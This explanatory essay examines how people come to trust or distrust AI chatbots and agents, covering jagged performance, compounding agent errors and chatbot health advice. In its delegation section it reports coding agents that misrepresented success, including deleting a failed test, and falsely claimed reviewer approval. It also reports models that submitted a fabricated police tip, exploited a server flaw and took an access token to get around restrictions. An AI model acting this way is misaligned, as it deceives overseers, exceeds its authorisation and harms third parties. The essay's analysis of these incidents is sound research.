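Most of Dewey's answers were useful, and it was the same chatbot whichever mistakes people saw, so parents who turned it down because of the baby food answer were probably showing undertrust. People lost the most trust over the odd mistakes, even though these were the least likely to hurt them. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice at once and look elsewhere, whereas an answer that is nearly on the subject could pass for a real one.

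In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux says that developers may not want to train models simply to give as many good answers as possible, because some mistakes damage trust more than others. Training a model to avoid odd mistakes would reduce the undertrust they cause. But a larger share of its remaining errors would look sensible, and users tend to miss those.

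### How well human difficulty predicts AI errors now

The mathematics results come from a model released years ago. Expecting AI to find hard what humans find hard does little harm if current models do find the same things hard, and in newer comparisons they partly do. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles that each had three human judgments. Models generally did better on puzzles where more of the human judgments were correct. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong, and the researchers couldn't identify a single reason.

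The questions that are hard for AI sometimes follow a pattern, though not one that a user would think of. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on Japanese quiz questions. The models had more trouble than people with questions whose answers were numbers or had no Wikipedia entry.

How hard people find a task can also fail to predict how well AI does it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short student answers, found that AI isn't reliably worse at grading the questions on which human graders disagree. It warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty". AI models also have trouble predicting which questions students find hard. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), larger models aren't necessarily better at this, and models tend to agree with each other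 on estimates that don't match students' results.

For longer tasks, human effort is a useful guide to how hard a task is for AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for a task that the agent has a 50% predicted chance of completing. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measure makes sense only because agents generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, as someone who projects human difficulty onto AI would expect.

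But the time a task takes a human leaves much of AI's performance unexplained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who saw it complete one of these tasks three times in a row could easily expect too much of it on another task of the same length.

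Nichols (2026) found a starker contrast in METR's results for individual tasks, in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an article on the defense website War on the Rocks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Mythos also wrote software exploits that would take an expert a working day, but couldn't solve a code-breaking challenge that no model in the results has solved.

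The ten-second failure is real evidence of uneven performance, meaning that a model succeeds on some tasks but fails on others that people judge similar or easier. It is weak evidence of how common such failures are. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model, so someone searching them for a surprising failure will probably find one even if the model is very reliable. The "30 hours" may also be rough, since as of January 2026 only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Stronger models have also appeared since METR tested Mythos Preview. Still, hardly anyone would check a ten-second task, though most people would check 30 hours of robotics work before using it.

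One analyst tried to find out what such surprises have in common. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* compared the results of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the success rates predicted from how long the tasks take humans. GPT-5.4 then graded each task on about 25 features, including how easily an agent could check its own work and how closely the task resembled likely training material. Almost none of the features helped explain where the models did better or worse than predicted. The analyst still believes that the unevenness is real and mainly blames the limits of the data and the method. Chatbot users have far less information than the analyst, so they are presumably less likely to foresee a surprising failure.

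### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Researchers disagree about whether AI's uneven performance, which many of them call "jaggedness", will last. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, expect it to. They warn that people who see a model's most impressive results may overestimate how well it does at its worst, which can lead them to trust it too much. They acknowledge the opposing view that jaggedness is limited to one stage of AI development, and that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to remove its own weaknesses.

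The proposed jaggedness index measures how much a model's performance relative to people varies across tasks. For each task, z is how far the model scores above or below the human average, divided by the standard deviation of human scores. The index is the standard deviation of z across all tasks, with very large values capped. With only two tasks, it is half the difference between the two values of z.

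One example compares a mathematics competition with a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both but much more on the puzzles, so the gap shrank.

Two tasks can't establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The index measures how far a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, not how reliable the model is. That makes it a good measure of how badly projection could mislead someone, but not of how often relying on the model would do harm. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a z of (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50 in mathematics and (100 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 1.57 on the puzzles, and so an index of 0.47, while a model that was equally mediocre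 at everything would have an index of zero.

Evidence across different kinds of work suggests that the gap will persist, though this evidence is older. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight, such as clicking through websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Both were growing at similar rates, so the ratio between them wasn't shrinking. If horizons double about every seven months, as they did for software between 2019 and 2025, AI would take about three years to reach today's software horizon in visual tasks if the gap is 40-fold, and about four if it is 100-fold. By then, its software horizon would have grown by the same factor.

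*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that AI remains uneven despite its rapid progress. Its clearest current example is that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, but this matters little to someone judging a chatbot's answers. The paper also cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which the best commercial systems were still far behind people at the end of 2025. AI now changes a lot in a year, so this result is weak evidence about the models people use now.

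Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. A new model can catch up with people on a task that its predecessor did badly, while AI's performance on other kinds of work stays several years behind its performance on software. Neither trend shows how often a current chatbot fails at something its users think is easy, and that rate matters most for deciding whether to check its answers. As the rate falls, fewer users will see such a failure. If a model gets one easy question in a thousand wrong, someone who asks it ten easy questions a week will wait about two years on average for the first error. Until then, users who assume that AI finds easy what they find easy have no reason to expect one.

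## What changes when a chatbot user hands a task to an agent

Delegation means handing a task to an AI system so that its output or actions take effect without the person redoing the work. If the woman in the example lets an agent answer her mail, her landlord may read its first error before she does. The months of good emails the chatbot helped her write are seriously flawed evidence about an agent, because she read every one before she sent it.

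Suppose a user has a chatbot draft her emails. 90% of the drafts are fine, and she catches and fixes nine in ten of the bad ones, so 99% of the emails she sends are fine (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). If an agent of the same quality sends them without her, only 90% are fine, and bad emails go out ten times as often. She could foresee this if she remembered how often she had corrected a draft, but if she remembers only how rarely an email caused trouble, she is crediting the chatbot with her own corrections.

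Chats about emails and recipes are poor evidence of how well an agent will handle a delegated task, and they can lead people to expect too much or too little. The best agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, but some people, especially those who have only used weaker models, underestimate them.

### A chat answer and a delegated task

| | Chat answer | Delegated task |
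|---|---|---|
| Who checks each step | The user reads the answer before acting on it | The agent, unless it stops to ask |
| Whether mistakes can be undone | The user can ignore a wrong answer | Some can't, such as a sent email |
| Steps that depend on earlier ones | Few, and the user can correct course after each reply | Often dozens |
| Access | Mostly what the user types or uploads | Files, accounts and other people's websites |
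| When instructions run out | The user sees the gap and adds a sentence | The agent fills the gap and acts |

The line between using a chatbot and using an agent isn't sharp. A programmer who pastes a chatbot's commands into a terminal without reading them has delegated the task, while someone who approves an agent's every action still has much of the protection of a chat. But approving 50 steps at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes, which may be more time than the task was worth. Many people will therefore stop approving each action, and Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* that agent software makes this increasingly easy.

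A user who doesn't watch the steps can still check the result, but often has little to go on except the agent's own summary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The study also found severe cases of agents evading oversight in about 2% of sessions, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work.

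Most sessions had neither problem, so a programmer could use an agent for weeks and reasonably conclude that its summaries are honest. But at 2% per session, the chance of at least one severe misrepresentation in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The sessions came from one public dataset and from the traffic of Zhang's organization, the AI oversight lab Transluce, so the rate elsewhere may be quite different.

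A misunderstanding can do more harm when the AI has access to the user's files and accounts. OpenClaw, the tool behind Summer Yue's agent, can run commands on the user's computer, browse the web, change files and send messages by email or WhatsApp. If a chatbot misunderstands a question about old receipts, the user gets a useless answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may open, move or delete the receipts.

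### How small error rates add up

If an agent does each step correctly 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the task, it will complete a 50-step task with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. Agents also catch some of their own errors, for instance by running a program and reading the error message. Let s be the chance that a step goes right, n the number of steps and r the share of its errors that the agent catches and repairs. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

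[1 − (1 − s) × (1 − r)]^n.

If the agent corrects four out of five errors, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step, no errors caught | Success if the agent catches four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% |

Self-correction helps a lot on long tasks and is one reason agents can now do a day's work. But the agent has to catch an error before the error does harm. If ten of the 50 steps can't be undone, and the agent notices its mistakes only after acting, it can correct errors only in the other 40. The success rate is then 0.998^40 × 0.99^10, or about 83%.

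A good chat record is weak evidence that an agent can complete a long task. Even 300 checked answers without a mistake only rule out an error rate above 1%. If each step of a delegated task were as easy as one of those answers, an agent with a 1% error rate would still fail a 50-step task 39% of the time. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks without an uncorrected error, an agent could leave only one such error in about 5,000 steps.

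The steps aren't fully independent, because errors lead to more errors. An agent that mistakes a landlord for a spammer may delete the landlord's messages, block the address and then report that the inbox contains nothing urgent. This dependence doesn't change the 61%, because the formula only requires each step to go right 99% of the time *when all the earlier steps have gone right*. But it does affect how much damage follows the first error and whether the agent can recover. An agent that has misread an instruction will tend to check its work against the same misreading, so it will catch far fewer errors of that kind than typing errors.

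The more serious problem is using one reliability figure for every task. Suppose an agent's steps are 100% reliable on half of its 50-step tasks and 98% reliable on the other half. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes (1 + 0.98^50) / 2, or about 68%, of the tasks, because the errors are concentrated in the harder half. A user whose tasks all fall in the easy half will never see the agent fail.

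The same issue arises when someone gives an agent the same job repeatedly. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it will succeed eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. So an agent that clears an inbox every Friday would be more likely than not to fail at least once in two months. But a 90% success rate could also mean that the agent always succeeds at 90% of jobs and always fails at the other 10%, in which case 90% of jobs would go well eight times in a row.

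Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5, for example, always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and never solved another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, it would average 50% overall and get eight successes in a row on about 33% of tasks. An agent with a 50% chance on every run of every task would do so on only 0.4%. A streak of successes is therefore quite good evidence about that one task, but much weaker evidence about another task that takes people just as long.

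### What reliability costs in task length

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to do it dependably. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes for a 50% chance of success, and about 25 minutes for an 80% chance.

If failures came at a constant rate during a task, the chance of finishing a task of t minutes would be 0.5^(t/137), which is 80% at about 44 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is shorter because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for a model, and the model fails at some short ones. If the curve that METR fits to its results held all the way to 99%, the horizon there would be about half a minute. That figure is not reliable enough to take literally, since a few odd failures on very short tasks could change it a lot. Still, someone who would rely on a model only if it succeeded 99% of the time probably can't get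 much guidance from a headline horizon measured in hours.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and current agents manage much longer tasks at either level of reliability. But METR's tasks are mostly technical, and an agent can often test its own work on them. It can't run a test to find out whether it has deleted an email its user needed.

Writing an email or a recipe takes a person a few minutes. Any agent that can handle tasks that take a person several hours should do these well nearly every time, so a user can't tell from months of success with them whether an agent is ready for a day-long task. To judge that, the user would need results from similar, longer tasks, for example from trials before deployment.

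### What agents do when instructions run out

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. The model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident and several others, some of them on US government websites.

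According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length, the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and submitting anything "destructive", but didn't forbid it to submit forms. One of the pages was about a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description, and submitted the form anonymously.

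If a chatbot user had asked for an example of a police tip, much the same text would have been a good answer. Anthropic says the model was apparently producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The text became a false statement to the police because the model could press the submit button. Most people hired for the same job would have understood that a ban on anything "destructive" covers a made-up murder tip, and an employer wouldn't think to spell it out. Chatbot users get little practice at spelling such things out, because the worst result of a vague request is usually an unwanted reply.

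The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The company took ten weeks to notice even though it had a full transcript of what its model had done, and an ordinary user with a long activity log is unlikely to notice such an action sooner.

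In most of the other incidents, a model met a restriction and found a way around it, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. A less capable model would probably have given up, so a better model can be riskier in this respect, at least until its developers have trained it to stop at such restrictions.

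The incident most like ordinary delegation happened during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, a kind of digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee. If the researcher had checked only whether the model got the data, this would have looked like a success.

The formula for the reliance threshold has no place for such a case, because it assumes that an output is either right or wrong. Let u be the chance that an agent does something its user wouldn't have authorized, whether or not it completes the task, and H the harm this causes. Delegating then brings, on average,

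p × G − (1 − p) × L − u × H.

Suppose the agent completes the task 98% of the time, and a failure does as much harm as a success does good (L = G). That success rate is well above the 50% threshold for delegating, but if there is also a 1% chance of an unauthorized action that does 100 times as much harm as a success does good, the average result is 0.98G − 0.02G − G, a small loss. Much of this harm may fall on other people, such as the police or the state agency, so a user who counts only their own losses will delegate too much. A chat record contains almost no information about u, since a chatbot that only returns text has few opportunities to do anything unauthorized.

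It is still unclear how large u is in everyday use. Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and the known outcomes are consistent with that. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. But Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it published the report before finishing its review.

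Tests may also make agents look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where agents on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models they studied succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model that misidentifies the purpose of a test may behave differently than it would for a real user. Anthropic's incidents, most of which came from tests, are therefore poor evidence of what agents do on a typical day. The statistics project is better evidence because it was real work.

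### How people decide what to delegate

People who know chatbots notice that an agent is different, at least after it has done something. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with the agent OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The agent worked with invented documents and a test email account, and the students rated it on five-point scales after each task.

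| Task | How well it did | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, even though sending it was part of the task. One acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning unhappiness with what an agent did on its own authority, even when it did it well. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without being asked.

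The students' trust varied with the task and not just with the agent, which Lee and See call functional specificity and recommend. The researchers argue that trust dropped because an email reaches another person and can't be unsent, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. Their evidence for the second point is the graded assignment, which they classed as high-stakes and irreversible. But the agent only picked out the file, and the student could check it before submitting anything, as with a chat answer. The students also thought the agent had done worst on the email, which could explain part of the drop in trust. It explains much less of their wish to be asked first, which was far stronger for the email than for any other task.

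The students gave these ratings after seeing the email go out, so the ratings don't show whether people would ask for a review in advance. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person read nine of 45 scenarios, which ranged from booking travel to support during emotional distress, and chose how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of mental health, physical health and work.

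Communication ranks surprisingly high in the survey, given that the students balked at an email. The survey may have included easier kinds of communication, and its respondents were imagining an agent that could do the task completely, whereas the students had just watched a real one send a message they hadn't read. People may underestimate how much they will mind this until it happens.

The answers people gave in their own words showed the same pattern. Among those open to some automation, 48% of usable responses asked the AI to do the task or produce the finished result, and 66% asked it to help or work alongside them (a response could do both). Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", where a human stays involved or has the final say. That may be true, since someone who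 asks for help probably expects to make the decision, and people don't mention everything they take for granted. But an agent has only the instructions it is given. When the researchers in the student experiment asked directly about approving important actions, average agreement was 4.6 out of 5, so people seem to want that control much more often than they think to ask for it.

The survey also comes close to measuring the step from casual use to delegation, though it covered only what people wanted to delegate, and nobody in it actually delegated a task. People who had already used AI for a particular task wanted to hand over more of it, even after the researchers allowed for their trust in the agent, their general attitude to AI and how often they used chatbots. Success in chat may encourage people to delegate, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks suit AI better, or if people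 who dislike a task both try AI on it and want to be rid of it. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Even people who insist on seeing a plan first may miss its flaws. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 248 people used an LLM agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. According to Wheeler and colleagues, the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how much people trusted the agent, how well calibrated that trust was and how well person and agent performed together. Pochampally and colleagues report from the same experiment that people easily misjudge an agent whose plan looks plausible but contains subtle errors. The students most often asked for better previews, which would have let them stop an email they didn't want but would help less if they couldn't tell a good plan from a bad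 one.

Ma and colleagues studied what happens when the work is hard to judge. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists half an hour to do part of a real hiring test for data scientists, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions included a note that the dataset didn't record who had left, so participants had to find a substitute for that information.

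Left to itself, the agent trained a model to predict the results of a rule it had made up. For example, it might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week and rarely meets their manager as likely to leave, then train a model to predict this label from working hours and meetings. The model relearns the rule, so its accuracy is 90% or more even though it has learned nothing about who actually leaves. Every later step, from the charts to the recommendations, is then based on a meaningless result. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 handed in work with this flaw. The researchers chose the task because the agent fails at it in this way, so 11 in 15 isn't a general failure rate.

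Participants who delegated more finished more of the task, but their solutions were more often invalid. Those with more expertise tended to break the problem into parts and question the agent's output, and they got less done in the time. Working this way would have helped them little on a task that the agent could do well. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and more satisfied, and found the work less demanding, but their solutions were no better.

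Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated. Twenty people are too few to confirm this, and the researchers treat all their findings as hypotheses. If this one holds up, surveys like that of Wheeler and colleagues show what people would like to keep for themselves but don't predict what they will hand over when they have half an hour to work and an agent that has just reported 90% accuracy.

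## What happens when people take health and legal questions to chatbots

Questions like the one about warfarin have become common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to figure out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among the users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful.

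Fewer people say they trust AI's health answers than find them helpful. PBS reports a Gallup poll in which people who had recently used AI for health information split almost evenly between trusting its accuracy, distrusting it and doing neither. Many people therefore probably use health answers they don't particularly trust. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organization, in which about 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health never followed up with a professional. Some of their questions won't have needed a doctor, but a poll can't show which ones.

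### What models know and what their users find out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people make such decisions. In this randomized trial, 1,298 people in the UK were given everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy, and had to say what the problem might be and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything they liked, and most chose a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

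The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The figures below come from Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* and Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

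People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming the condition and no better at deciding what to do. Deciding what to do matters more for their safety, and the models were less accurate at it than at naming the condition. Even someone who gave the chatbot every detail and followed its advice exactly would have made the right choice only a little more than half of the time.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a scenario, but only 65 to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants often left out details, and Digital Health Insights adds that some supplied new information partway through, which could change the answer. The models also contributed to the gap by sometimes giving wrong information or focusing on irrelevant terms. According to *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, one user was advised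 to lie down in a dark room, while another was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

More was lost after the model had answered. If a model named a relevant condition in 65% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of its users gave one as their final answer, then the share of its correct suggestions that users failed to pass on was at least

1 − 34.5/65, or about 47%.

The share is 53% if we use 73% instead of 65%. Excess trust can't explain this loss, because these users were given a correct suggestion and didn't use it. They may not have been able to tell it from the wrong ones, much as readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones by their prose. The problems in the trial were therefore mostly poor questions and unused answers, along with some poor answers.

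Participants faced no real danger, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with real chest pain knows how it feels and might describe it more fully, but might also be too frightened to describe it well. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told Heise that it is somewhat misleading to say the models do better "alone", because people with expertise probably wrote the queries for those tests. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a case someone already organized and what a patient types.

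The woman in the example had closed most of that gap herself by mentioning the warfarin. If she had asked only what to take for a sore back, a chatbot might reasonably have suggested ibuprofen, which could have been dangerous for her. An exam question includes the crucial fact, so a model's exam results can't show whether it would have asked for it. In 26 of 30 comparisons in the trial, models did better on medical exam questions than people did with their help. In some cases, a model scored over 80% while its users scored below 20%.

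Older symptom checkers ask for missing details. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a September 2025 test with ten invented cases, the online checker of Britain's NHS 111 service flagged three emergencies on its opening page and asked between 8 and 22 questions about each of the others. ChatGPT asked one question about one case, and Gemini asked none. The chatbots had little need to ask because the cases were already written out, and 27 of the study's 30 results were correct. A real user who types one vague sentence would need those questions much more.

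### Newer models and emergencies

The models in the trial are now old, but newer ones don't always give more accurate advice on how urgently someone needs care. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. The researchers found no overall improvement with newer models, though reasoning models had become more accurate on cases where people could look after themselves.

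ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, did worse. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of it, published in Nature Medicine that February. In that study, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the chatbot failed to send 51.6% of emergencies to the emergency department. OpenAI told the public that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026), but finding the cause of symptoms is among the most common reasons people in the Pew survey gave for using chatbots.

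Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6% figure comes from only four cases, each in 16 versions, which gave 33 failures in 64 responses. ChatGPT Health got the basic version right in three of the four cases. The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions, which isn't how people use it.

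They gave the same four cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format.

| How the researchers posed the case | Emergencies rated less urgent than they were |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer as a single letter | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answer in the model's own words | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because in every one of those failures the model told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no level for same-day care, so that advice was counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. The effect of the format also varies. In a separate test with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

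These results make the newer models look safer than the headline figure did, but no patients took part. About 60% of the free-text answers included advice to seek more urgent care if some further sign was present. This is sensible advice that a doctor would also give over the phone, but it depends on the patient checking for the sign and acting on it. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to use the information they got from a model.

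Other people's opinions in a patient's message can also affect a chatbot's advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Health often changed its advice in borderline cases when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Most of these changes were toward less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain. Someone who mentions that their husband thinks it's just heartburn may get advice influenced by his opinion and mistake it for an independent one.

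Some models instead overestimate urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognized all 28 psychiatric emergencies but rated the urgency of only 45.5% of the 112 cases correctly, and on average its ratings were too high. A needless visit usually does less harm than a missed emergency, but people who learn that a chatbot tends to overestimate urgency have a reason to ignore it when they do need urgent care.

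### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

In Bean and colleagues' trial, people had to get answers from a chatbot themselves. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people finished answers instead. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people without medical training rated a mix of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

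| Answer | Share of ratings that called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Tendency to follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance.

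Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust AI's medical answers too much, but part of their data counts against this. The physicians who classed the AI's answers by accuracy knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. An answer could also be classed as "low accuracy" if most of the physicians had marked it "maybe" and none had marked it wrong. So the participants may have been roughly right to rate GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors similarly, especially since the doctors' answers were short forum posts, some hard to follow.

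The comparison between the two kinds of GPT-3 answer is more reliable, because the same physicians rated both under the same conditions. Participants' trust was only 0.2 points lower for the answers the physicians rated worse. If the physicians' ratings were right, participants trusted poor answers too much, and poor questions were not the cause. But the participants were only imagining themselves as the patient, and GPT-3 is much less capable than any chatbot they would use now.

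*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, describes surveys of people's willingness to use chatbots for self-diagnosis and experiments on whether they would follow the advice. The review notes that both relied mostly on what people said they would do. Court cases give some idea of their actual behavior. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the suit, ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless over several weeks and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while people around him urged him to go to the hospital. In July 2025 he went into intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

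If his account is accurate, the answers were poor and he trusted them too much. He also set aside better evidence from people who could see him, which is automation bias in the narrow sense. The reliance threshold for advice to stay home with symptoms like these is very high, because a missed embolism does far more harm than an unnecessary hospital trip. These are one side's allegations in one case, so they can't show how often this happens.

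### When the alternative is no doctor at all

Comparing a chatbot with a doctor may seem unfair when many people can't see a doctor. In the Gallup poll, 16% of recent users of AI for health said they used it because they couldn't get access to a provider, and 14% because they couldn't pay for a visit. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that one in five users gave cost or access as a major reason. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that the need for these tools "is real".

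The objection holds for people who have to decide alone, since any answer better than their own guess helps them. But more people use AI alongside a doctor than in place of one. In the Gallup poll, 59% of recent users had used it to research a problem before a visit. They can wait for the doctor's answer, so a chatbot's answer isn't necessarily good enough to act on just because it is better than their own guess.

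Bean and colleagues' trial already addressed this objection, because its control group had no doctor either. They used search engines and whatever else they normally would, and chose the right course of action as often as people with chatbots did. For someone without a doctor, GPT-4o was therefore no better than a web search at this task. Current models may well be better, but testing that would require a trial with ordinary users and a control group.

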